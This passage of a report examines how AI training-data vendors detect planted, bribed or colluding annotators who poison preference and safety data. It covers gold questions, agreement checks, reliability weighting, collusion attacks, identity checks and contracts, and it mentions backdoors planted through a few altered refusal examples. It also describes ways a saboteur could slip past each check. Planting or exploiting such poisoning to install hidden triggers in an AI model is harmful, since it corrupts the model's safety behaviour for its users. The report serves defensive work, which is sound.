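| Working speed | Rushing and automated answers | Anyone who takes their time | The project loses a fast expert |
| Agreement with others | Random answers | Slants that resemble honest disagreement, and groups that agree with each other | The data loses a minority's honest opinions |
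| Shared devices or payees | One person with several accounts | Separate people who follow the same instructions | Relatives or housemates lose their accounts |
| Matching answers | Coordinated workers who see the same items | Groups whose members rarely see the same items | Honest people who share a mistake look like accomplices |

### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed in with ordinary tasks to test the annotator. An example rule in Toloka's 2023 documentation bars annotators from a project for ten days if they get fewer than 75% of their last ten gold questions right. The first check comes after seven gold questions.

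Suppose an annotator completes 480 items in a month, 24 of them gold questions. An honest annotator with a 10% error rate will fail about 2.4 of the gold questions. A planted worker who deliberately alters a quarter of all items, and makes the usual mistakes on the rest, has an error rate of 32.5% and will fail about 7.8.

Both numbers vary by chance, although the difference between them looks large. If the vendor flags everyone who fails six or more, it will catch about 84% of such planted workers and wrongly flag 2.8% of honest annotators. On a project with 10,000 annotators, 18 of them planted, it would flag about 15 planted workers and 275 honest people. Interviewing each of them about their work for 15 minutes would take about 72 hours, which a large vendor could manage. Banning them all would take work away from the 275 honest people.

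Toloka's example rule is stricter. An honest annotator with the same error rate has a 7% chance of failing three or more of any given ten gold questions. Over 24 gold questions, the rule would bar at least 13% of such annotators at some point.

If the planted worker alters only items on a subject that the gold questions never cover, the expected number of failures stays at 2.4 and the count looks normal. Spreading the gold questions across all subjects helps only a little. If 2% of them concern a particular country, the planted worker will see one of those about every two months, and a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. The vendor could add more gold questions, but they already take up 5% of the items in this example, and Toloka points out that the client pays for them out of the same budget as the real work.

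Gold questions are also hard to write for preference comparisons. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that the usual quality checks do not carry over to this work, because annotators differ and no item has a known right answer. A vendor can still use pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong. These will expose people who choose at random, but a planted worker can answer them honestly and give slanted answers only on questions of opinion.

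### What reviewers look for

When a task has no known answer, a reviewer can judge the work. The best public evidence of what reviewers look for comes from the internal documents Cox obtained about OpenAI's contractors, and it mostly concerns secret use of AI. The instructions call AI-detection tools unreliable and tell reviewers to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers are not allowed to use even Grammarly or AI translation to write their comments.

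One contractor told Cox that using AI is "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed at once, and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another showed him what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using chatbots to complete projects and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. Mercor did not describe the tools in its statement, so it may have meant its monitoring software.

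Reviewers must not reveal what made them suspicious, but contractors post examples in their shared Slack channels and ask one another whether a text is AI-written. One contractor said the answer is usually yes. Anyone in those channels can learn much of what the reviewers are trying to keep secret.

Cox quotes no instruction to check whether an annotator's judgements lean in one direction, so the many dismissals for using AI are poor evidence that reviewers would notice a slant.

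Reviewers might still notice a slant by chance. Suppose a reviewer rereads 10% of the 480 items and recognises one in ten of the altered judgements among them. If the planted worker altered a quarter of all items, the reviewer would have about a 70% chance of noticing at least one. If the worker altered only the ten items about one country, the chance would be about 10%, and a reviewer who did notice one would probably send it back as a mistake.

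### Working speed

Clients can also set a minimum time for each batch of tasks, as on Toloka, and bar people who skip several batches in a row. A minimum time catches automated answers and people who click without reading, but it does little against a patient planted worker and can penalise an expert who recognises the right answer immediately.

A daily cap on each person's work is more useful, because it stops one fast worker or shared account from supplying a large share of the data. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) had 1,436 annotators label images and combined daily limits with response-time blocking, gold questions and a varying number of judgements per image. The annotators supplied 438,667 judgements, an average of about 305 each. Even with roughly four judgements per image, the researchers could not settle on a label for about 9,500 of the 104,450 images.

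Vendors that act on these signals sometimes give annotators little explanation. Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding* quotes a Business Insider report about five people whose accounts the data vendor Handshake suspended without warning. Four of them received no pay for their work. Handshake told one that they had broken at least one of three requirements, including accurate credentials and the time taken on tasks. An honest person would struggle to answer such a vague accusation.

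TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes public Google Docs in which Scale listed contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "cheating". Other files named people Scale had "mistakenly banned". Such lists could help an adversary choose whom to bribe or blackmail.

Amazon Mechanical Turk let suspended workers appeal, and each appeal started a separate investigation. It also investigated clients who rejected an unusually large share of work, to check whether they were penalising workers unfairly.

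### Agreement with other annotators

Clients can compare annotators if several people judge the same items. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) had eight Mechanical Turk workers label each Reddit post as for Brexit, against it or neither. The first two batches, of 1,000 posts each, had agreement scores of 0.746 and 0.710, well below the 0.80 the researchers expected. They found several prolific workers who were labelling without reading.

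The researchers measured how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other seven, then removed those who scored badly and had others redo the labels. Agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. The careless workers had passed Mechanical Turk's usual filters, including an approval rate of at least 98%. The researchers blame clients who approve bad work for fear of poor reviews from workers.

The paper calls these workers malicious, but they seem to have been saving effort. Checking workers' answers against the majority would be much less likely to expose a selective saboteur. Most of the posts were "neither", so a worker who deliberately mislabeled only the rare pro-Brexit posts would still have agreed with the majority nearly every time.

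Planted workers are harder to spot in preference comparisons because honest people often disagree. On Anthropic's 2022 project, workers and researchers chose the same answer about 63% of the time. If an annotator would normally agree with a colleague at that rate but reversed a quarter of their choices, agreement would fall to 56.5%. The vendor would need about 350 shared items for an 80% chance of detecting this, if it accepted a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest annotator. If honest people agreed 90% of the time, about 20 shared items would be enough.

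A planted worker who reversed every choice about one country would stand out more on that subject, and the vendor would need only about 21 shared items to notice. If the worker judged ten items about that country a month, collecting enough would take about two months, even if someone else also judged every one. The vendor would also have to know which subject to examine. If it tested each annotator on 100 subjects with the same 5% error rate, it would wrongly flag each honest annotator on about five of them.

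Removing people who disagree can also change what the model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not express a real opinion, because people often answer questions they have no view on or make up their minds on the spot. When the researchers dropped highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. A consistent lean in an annotator's ratings is therefore only weak evidence that the person is working for somebody else, though a client should still investigate it.

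Agreement also takes time to measure. Toloka's *Majority vote* help page includes a question from clients about whether a cheater could click through many tasks before enough other people have voted. The vendor can limit the damage by capping how much a new annotator can submit before others have judged the same items.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

A simple majority vote counts every annotator equally, but many researchers instead estimate how reliable each annotator is and give the more reliable ones more influence. The 1979 Dawid–Skene method starts by treating the majority answer on each item as provisionally correct. It then estimates how often each annotator gives each possible answer, depending on which answer is correct, and uses these estimates to recalculate which answers are probably correct. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

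For a question with two answers, an annotator who is right with probability *a*, whichever answer is correct, gets a vote worth

weight = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

An annotator with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2 and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.4, so one annotator at 90% slightly outweighs five at 60%. Someone who was right only 10% of the time would get a weight of −2.2, so their votes would count as evidence for the opposite answer. If Cox's anonymous saboteur had always chosen the worst answer, this method could have made those answers useful, while answers chosen at random would have had a weight of zero.

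*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to preference comparisons and gives the more reliable ones greater influence during training. The method assumes each comparison has a true preference behind it. That may be reasonable when one answer contains an error, but on a political question it could lead the method to treat honest annotators in the minority as unreliable.

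A second weakness is that these methods reward workers for agreeing with the estimated answer. Planted workers can gain influence by answering honestly on most items, then use it on the few they care about. A group of them can also shift the estimate towards its own answers, which makes its members look more reliable than they are.

### When planted workers coordinate

Fang, Sun and colleagues measured this effect on numerical ratings in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021). In one of their datasets, 38 workers had rated the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The researchers added four simulated malicious workers, about 10% of the workforce. Together they added one rating to each targeted text. With one common weighting method, the average squared error on those texts rose to 93.69, equivalent to a shift of nearly ten points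 on the 200-point scale.

Where the malicious workers had little chance of changing the result, they behaved much like the honest majority, which improved their reliability scores and gave them more influence elsewhere. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of malicious workers to 20%, those workers generally received higher weights than the honest ones. A vendor that gave more work to the annotators it rated most reliable could therefore end up giving more work to malicious ones.

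This attacker knew more than a planted annotator normally would, including the weighting method and every honest rating. The attack weakened when the attacker could see fewer ratings. Vendors therefore have good reason to keep annotators from seeing one another's scores, even though this makes it harder for honest annotators to learn from their colleagues.

Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first sorts an item's ratings from lowest to highest, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and keeps the median of those averages. Suppose eight honest annotators rate a chatbot's reply 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and two planted workers both give it 7. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 4.6. Sorting the ratings into five pairs gives averages of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 7, and their median is 4, the same as the honest annotators' average. The defence works less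 well with more planted workers. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers, the average squared error was still 14.57, equivalent to an error of nearly four degrees.

The second defence removes the workers whose ratings change the results most. It reduced the error further, but the client must know that an attack is happening and how many attackers there are. If a client assumed that 10% of a 40-person team was malicious, the method would remove four people even if everyone was honest, and they might include an expert who was right when the others were wrong.

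For questions with a fixed set of answers, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, compared majority voting, Dawid–Skene and GLAD, a method that also estimates how difficult each item is. They added simulated bad workers to four real datasets until these workers supplied half of all labels. When the added workers answered at random, Dawid–Skene and GLAD lost little accuracy, but majority voting became less accurate on two of the datasets. When the added workers all gave the same randomly chosen answer to each item, all three methods lost a lot of accuracy on every dataset.

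Ueda and colleagues also tried giving less weight to an answer when the worker was more likely to have answered that item, which mainly reduces the influence of prolific workers. This consistently improved accuracy against the colluding workers. But the simulated colluders answered every item, which made them the most prolific workers and about the easiest case for this correction. It might not reduce the influence of a group whose members each did an ordinary amount of work.

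In a separate simulation, the correction made majority voting less accurate unless the workers who answered most often tended to be less accurate than the others. On Anthropic's 2022 project, giving less weight to the few people who did most of the work would have limited what a planted worker among them could do, but might also have reduced the influence of some of the best data.

A long record of good work doesn't offer much protection either. *RDPP-TD* (2025) is a scheme for data that people collect with their phones, and it is designed to withstand colluding workers. It measures reputation as successful tasks divided by all tasks. An annotator with 450 successes and 50 failures would have a reputation of 0.90. Ten more failures, all on one subject, would lower it only to 0.88.

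### Accounts that belong together

Methods that combine answers usually treat each account as a separate person, so a vendor also needs to find groups of accounts that one person or team controls. Shared devices and payment details are the most direct evidence. Toloka allows one account per person on Toloka Annotators. It permanently bans anyone who has more, and they lose any earnings. It also requires documents when someone changes country and may block withdrawals for up to seven days after someone changes their phone number. That delay could give a vendor time to notice that somebody else has taken over an account.

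Device and payment links work best against a careless operator with many accounts. They would miss a group of recruited workers who each have their own computer and bank account. They could also connect two honest annotators who live together and share a laptop. A permanent ban and lost wages would be a severe penalty for sharing a laptop, so a vendor should look for further evidence before imposing it.

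Matching answers can provide that evidence, and shared mistakes are much more revealing than shared correct answers. Suppose two annotators both label 25 of the same items, and each makes an honest mistake on 10% of them. On questions with two possible answers, they would make the same mistake on 0.25 items on average. If both followed instructions to alter the same quarter of the items, they would share more than six wrong answers.

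On a large project, however, any two annotators seldom see the same item. With three judgements per item and random assignment, two people on a team of 40 who each judge 480 items would share about 25 items on average. On a project with 10,000 annotators, they would share about 0.1. Random assignment makes it harder for planted workers to vote together, but it removes most of the evidence that they are coordinating. A vendor that already suspects a group can get that evidence by giving its members the same test items and keeping their answers out of the training data.

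Comparing every pair of annotators would also produce many false links. Ten thousand annotators form about 50 million pairs, so a test that wrongly linked one pair in 100,000 would still produce about 500. Vendors would do better to compare answers among accounts that already share a device, payee or referrer.

Many unrelated annotators can also look like a coordinated group if they secretly ask the same chatbot, because they will tend to repeat its mistakes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, treat this as a form of collusion. In their method, the client has AI models label some of the same items, then measures how much workers' answers agree beyond what the AI labels explain. Workers whose answers add nothing to the chatbot's get low scores, and the client does not need to know the right answers.

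On real datasets, the method detected people who were making little effort. But planted workers who followed shared instructions would also agree with each other in ways that chatbot use could not explain. The method could presumably score their coordination as careful human judgement, so a vendor should not clear a group it suspects for other reasons just because the group scores high.

Vendors can also use gold questions to test a whole group of workers at once. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a method that groups workers with similar answers, then uses gold questions to identify the groups that one attacker controls. The method detected these groups accurately and cheaply in experiments, but an attacker who recognised the gold questions could avoid detection.

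Testing workers as a group also makes gold questions more useful on narrow subjects. In the earlier example, one planted worker would see a gold question about the country every two months, but a group of 18 would see about nine in a month. If the group altered all its answers about that country, it would get all nine wrong, while honest annotators with a 10% error rate would get about one wrong.

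## Choosing safeguards and testing a vendor

A client can't keep out every planted or bribed annotator, but it can limit what each one could do. When it orders data, it can set rules about who works on the project, how they get their items and how much each person supplies. It can also write duties into the contract and test whether the vendor fulfils them. The table starts with measures that protect the most sensitive data and ends with those that help a client recover after something goes wrong.

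| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted pool | Strangers work on safety-critical data | Slow recruitment | OpenAI's team of about 40 for InstructGPT |
| Random assignment | Annotators pick the subject they want to influence | Less freedom to match people with items | Anthropic's red-teaming project, for choosing the model |
| Cap on each person's share | One prolific person supplies much of the data | More people to recruit and check | The image-labelling study *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, as a daily limit |
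| Separate prompt writers and judges | One person plants a trigger and rewards the bad answer | A second person has to read everything | OpenAI's Project Lily, where users write the prompts |
| Several vendors | One vendor has weak checks | More management, and more companies holding secrets | OpenAI, which has used Mercor and Handshake |
| Record tying items to workers | The client can't find a bad worker's data | Personal data to protect | Anthropic in 2022, judging by its figures on who did most of the work |
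| Limits on subcontracting | Work passes to people nobody has checked | Slower expansion | Mechanical Turk's ban on shared accounts, which binds workers only |
| Duty to report fraud | The vendor closes bad accounts and tells nobody | Investigations and replacement data | Unclear, because these contracts are usually confidential |

### A small pool for the most sensitive data

Examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests deserve more protection than most data. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor by altering only about 22 of these examples, along with some comparisons. Ten people, each writing six an hour for 20 hours a week, could produce the full set of 4,500 in under four weeks. A client could interview all ten and confirm their qualifications, which it could hardly do for 10,000 annotators.

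Some clients on Mechanical Turk already do something similar to get better work. *Algorithms of Suspicion* (Irani, 2026) describes clients who keep lists of workers they trust, give their tasks only to those people and sometimes talk to them on Slack. Irani considers these clients exceptions, because much of the platform's appeal is that clients don't have to manage anyone.

Anyone who bribed one member of a pool of ten could influence a tenth of the examples, so the client would still need a second person to read them.

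### Who chooses the subject

Random assignment stops annotators from choosing the subjects they work on, unless they can skip items freely. A client should ask the vendor to record and limit skips. Expert projects need to match questions to annotators' expertise, but the vendor can still assign heart questions at random among its cardiologists.

Having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers protects mainly against hidden triggers. According to Rando and Tramèr, Anthropic did not explore this in 2022 because it got good results with one annotator doing both. A client might therefore pay for a second annotator without seeing better data. If the second annotator needed three minutes to read each conversation, 50,000 items would take an extra 2,500 hours, or $50,000 at $20 an hour. The harmlessness comparisons would be a sensible place to start, because a trigger could do the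 most damage there.

### A cap on each person's work

Suppose a client orders 50,000 items and lets each annotator supply at most 250, or 0.5% of the total. Anyone who wanted to supply 5%, or 2,500 items, would need at least ten accounts. Without the cap, one fast worker could supply almost that many items in a month.

The client would also need at least 200 annotators. If each would otherwise do 480 items, 105 would be enough, so the vendor would have to recruit, train and check another 95, and might lower its standards to find them.

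The larger workforce is still much safer against people who act separately. If each annotator has an independent 1% chance of being malicious, a team of 40 has about a 6% chance of including at least two malicious people, enough to supply 5% of the data if everyone does an equal share. With 200 annotators, the chance of having the ten needed to supply 5% is about 1 in 25,000. But an organisation that plants workers chooses how many to plant, and the cap would only force it to obtain more accounts.

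The cap also does little if one person controls many accounts. Mugo, the Kenyan team manager who spoke to AlgorithmWatch, claimed that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. At 250 items each, 40 accounts could supply 10,000 items, or 20% of this dataset, without any of them exceeding the cap.

A vendor should therefore apply the limit per person where it can, and set a joint limit for accounts that share a device, payee or referrer. A joint limit is also less severe than a ban. Irani describes a mother and son who worked from the same home internet connection. Amazon suspended their Mechanical Turk accounts because it assumed they were one person trying to get paid twice for the same study. With a joint limit, both could have kept working on different items while Amazon investigated.

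Caps also limit how much work honest annotators can do. At six items an hour, someone would reach the 250-item cap after about 42 hours and then need other work. Short contracts make bribes more tempting, so a vendor that uses caps should try to offer people another project when they reach the limit.

### Using more than one vendor

Splitting an order between two vendors limits the damage if one has poor checks, but the same person may work for both. Fowler, the Hollywood writer, worked on contracts for five platforms in eight months. If each vendor allowed 250 items per person, someone working for both could supply 500 without either noticing. An independent auditor could compare the two lists of payees without showing either company the other's, if the annotators' privacy rights allow it.

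A second vendor also needs the client's confidential instructions, which gives intruders another place to steal them from. For a small, sensitive dataset, one carefully tested vendor may be the better choice.

### What to put in the contract

A record that ties each item to an annotator lets the client remove everything that came from a bad account. The client doesn't need names, because the vendor can give each annotator a code and keep the list that connects codes to people. The record should also show who reviewed each item.

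Removing items is much easier before training than afterwards, so a client could keep a new annotator's work out of training until that person has passed an unannounced identity check. If the vendor checked a random 5% of sessions, this would take a long time, so it would probably want to check newcomers more often.

The contract should also require the vendor to name its recruiting firms and subcontractors and to get permission before adding another. AlgorithmWatch describes "chain lengthening", in which work that a developer outsources to a company such as Outlier is passed further down into the black market for accounts. A contract clause won't stop an annotator who is already breaking the rules by renting out an account, but it would help more when a vendor that is short of people hands work to another company. Requiring permission may mean the client waits longer for urgent data.

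A vendor that discovers a fraudulent account has a commercial reason to close it quietly. The contract could give the vendor five working days to tell the client about any such account that supplied the client's data and to list the affected items. It would be better to require free replacement items for cases the vendor reports and a penalty for those it conceals than to fine it for every case, which would give it a reason to stop looking for fraud.

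### Testing the vendor's promises

One way to test a vendor is to run an exercise with test accounts. A senior manager at the vendor approves the plan in writing, but the people who run the project don't know who the testers are. The testers use their own identity documents, so nobody has to forge an identity, and the vendor keeps everything they submit out of the training data.

Some testers could apply for expert work outside their field. Others could pass the checks and then let a colleague take over, to see how long the vendor takes to notice. A few could favour one side on a subject the client has chosen in advance. Nobody should offer fake bribes to genuine annotators, who might then ignore or mistrust the real reporting channel. Instead, a tester can report an invented offer so the client can see what happens to the report.

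The client should agree beforehand on what a good result would be. For example, a vendor might claim to check faces in 5% of work sessions, and 20 testers might each hand over their accounts for 20 sessions. If the claim is true and every check works, the vendor should catch about 13 of the testers, and there is only about a 2% chance that it would catch eight or fewer. A result that low would be good evidence that the checks are rarer or weaker than claimed.

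The client can also have a sample of active workers verified again, with a live face check and a few questions about their recent work. The best way to choose them is to draw items at random and verify whoever produced them, because the people who supply the most data are then the most likely to be checked. On a project like Anthropic's in 2022, where about 20 people did 80% of the work, 300 items would come from roughly 80 people at most. Checking 80 people at 15 minutes each would take 20 hours.

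If all 300 items came from people who passed, the client could be 95% confident that people who would fail supplied no more than about 1% of the data. If five items came from people who failed, such people probably supplied between 0.5% and 4% of the data. The vendor should report annotators who don't respond as a separate group. Counting them as passes could hide rented accounts, but some will be ill or have found other work, so it would be unfair to count them all as frauds.

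Finally, the client can ask how many accounts the vendor closed for fraud on the client's own project, how long each had been working, how many items each had delivered and how the vendor found out. It should also ask how many suspensions the vendor later reversed. The number of closures is a poor basis for comparing vendors, because a high number may mean that a vendor looks carefully, and a vendor that has never found fraud on a project with thousands of people has probably not looked very hard. The time between an account's first item and its closure is more useful.

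| Test | Result that should count as failure |
|---|---|
| Testers hand over their accounts | The vendor catches far fewer than its stated rate of checks predicts |
| Testers apply outside their field | They pass as often as ordinary applicants |
| Testers slant answers on one subject | Nobody notices before they reach the share of the data that the client considers dangerous |
| A tester reports a bribe | Nobody at the vendor investigates within a week |
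| Fresh checks on the people behind 300 items | More than three items come from people who fail, or more than 30 from people who don't respond |
| Request for fraud figures | The vendor has none, or cannot list the items that a closed account supplied |

These thresholds are only a starting point for negotiation. A client buying safety-critical data from ten people should not accept a single failed identity check.

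### Sanctions, face data and supply chains

US sanctions bar American companies from most business with North Korea. The US Treasury can impose civil penalties even when a company did not know whom it was paying. Searching sanctions lists is not enough to comply, because the workers in the Wang case used the names of Americans who were not on those lists. A vendor also needs to verify identities and watch for payment accounts that receive several people's wages.

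The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts how a vendor can do this. It treats face data that identifies a person as especially sensitive, and a company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use it. Consent must be freely given, and European regulators have long doubted that workers can freely agree when refusing might cost them their income.

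*Data Laws at Work* (2025) credits the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive with making the EU a leader in digital rights for platform workers. The directive bans platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of faces, but does not rule out comparing a worker's face with a photo that the same worker supplied earlier. It therefore appears to prevent a vendor from comparing each European applicant's face with those of all its existing account holders. It also requires a human to decide on suspensions and gives workers a right to written reasons. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so vendors should check the version in each country where they have annotators.

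In the United States, the rules on face data vary by state. Illinois requires a company to explain in writing why it collects face scans and to get written permission before collecting them. People can sue companies that don't comply.

Official guidance on AI data offers less help with malicious annotators. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advised developers to track where their data comes from and to use digital signatures. A signature could show that somebody had altered a rating after the annotator submitted it, but not whether the annotator was honest.

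Supply-chain laws mostly protect the workers. AlgorithmWatch points to an EU directive on corporate due diligence, which requires large companies to prevent serious abuses at their suppliers. The EU has since postponed it.

### The complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, each concerning an individual Outlier worker (noyb, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026). The four authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same practices. None had ruled on the complaints by 28 October, and their claims are still allegations.

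According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that followed people while they worked, allegedly recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that someone could reconstruct a video of a whole work session from the resulting file.

noyb also alleges that trackers sent information to Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) lists contact details and the pages that workers visited among this information, but points out that sending it does not prove anyone used it for advertising. If noyb is right, clients also have a security problem, because outside companies might be able to work out who is on which project. One of them would be Facebook's owner, Meta, which competes with several of Scale's other clients.

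The complaints about identity checks matter more for catching planted workers. noyb argues that Outlier's repeated document and face checks, which the company Persona carries out, break EU rules on biometric data. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* confirms that Scale may collect such images at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". On paper, Scale therefore appears to have one of the few checks that could expose a rented account.

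Scale rejects the claims and says workers consented. It told Reuters that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and protect confidential projects, according to The Straits Times. It also said it does not sell workers' personal data. Some projects use a separate tool that records the screen, which Scale said workers choose to turn on. Under terms Outlier published in August 2026, this tool takes about one image a minute on some projects and may capture private messages, according to Centrum.cz.

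Vendors would lose very little security if regulators objected only to the advertising trackers, because trackers such as TikTok's aren't needed to identify who is using an account. A ruling against repeated face checks would be much more serious. Vendors can make such a ruling less likely by telling workers why each check happens, keeping only the original photo and the result of each later comparison, and offering a video call with a human as an alternative.

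### What stricter checks cost honest workers

Every additional check will wrongly flag some people. After Amazon reinstated the mother in Irani's example, it gave her a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended their account for breaching its policy while they were waiting for their first $20 to $30, and that they never received the money or a proper explanation. These are individual complaints, and Irani works closely with a group that helps suspended workers, so neither source can show how often vendors wrongly suspend workers.

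The vendors have little incentive to find out. Irani notes that Amazon has to be careful about blocking shoppers because it wants their money, but that it turns away would-be Mechanical Turk workers and can easily replace those it suspends. Workers may also find it hard to contest a vendor's decisions. SOMO cites a 2024 report that one crowdwork platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

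Irani proposes that platforms pay wrongly suspended workers their estimated lost earnings, plus something for the stress and the time spent resolving the mistake. If a vendor wrongly suspended 100 people for two weeks, and each normally earned $400 a week, the lost wages would come to $80,000. In less serious cases, the vendor could let people keep working and withhold their data until it has investigated. It would pay the same wages, but could still deliver the honest annotators' work afterwards.

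People disagree about how much a vendor should tell someone it suspects. Irani argues that secure systems should withstand an adversary who knows how they work, and that openness helps people find mistakes. That principle doesn't fit fraud detection very well, because people like Mugo could change many of the signals if they knew about them. But a vendor can tell an annotator that it believes somebody else used the account on a particular day, and let them respond, without revealing which signals it used.

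False alarms may also affect people in poorer countries more. In 2018, researchers who used Mechanical Turk saw nonsense answers from people with identical locations and feared that bots were filling in their surveys. CloudResearch, a crowdsourcing company, investigated and concluded that the answers came from real people, often in South Asia. These workers did badly on some tasks but outperformed Americans on tasks that suited their cultural knowledge. A client that had banned them all would have lost some good annotators.

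According to GIZ (2026), data workers are concentrated in the Global South, where many young people are unemployed. Excluding whole countries therefore takes work from people with few alternatives. Irani reports that some Indian workers whom Amazon refused an account shared one login and worked around the clock. Except where sanctions forbid it, a vendor could let people in these countries register under their own names and restrict only its most sensitive projects by location. The vendor would then at least know who and where they were.
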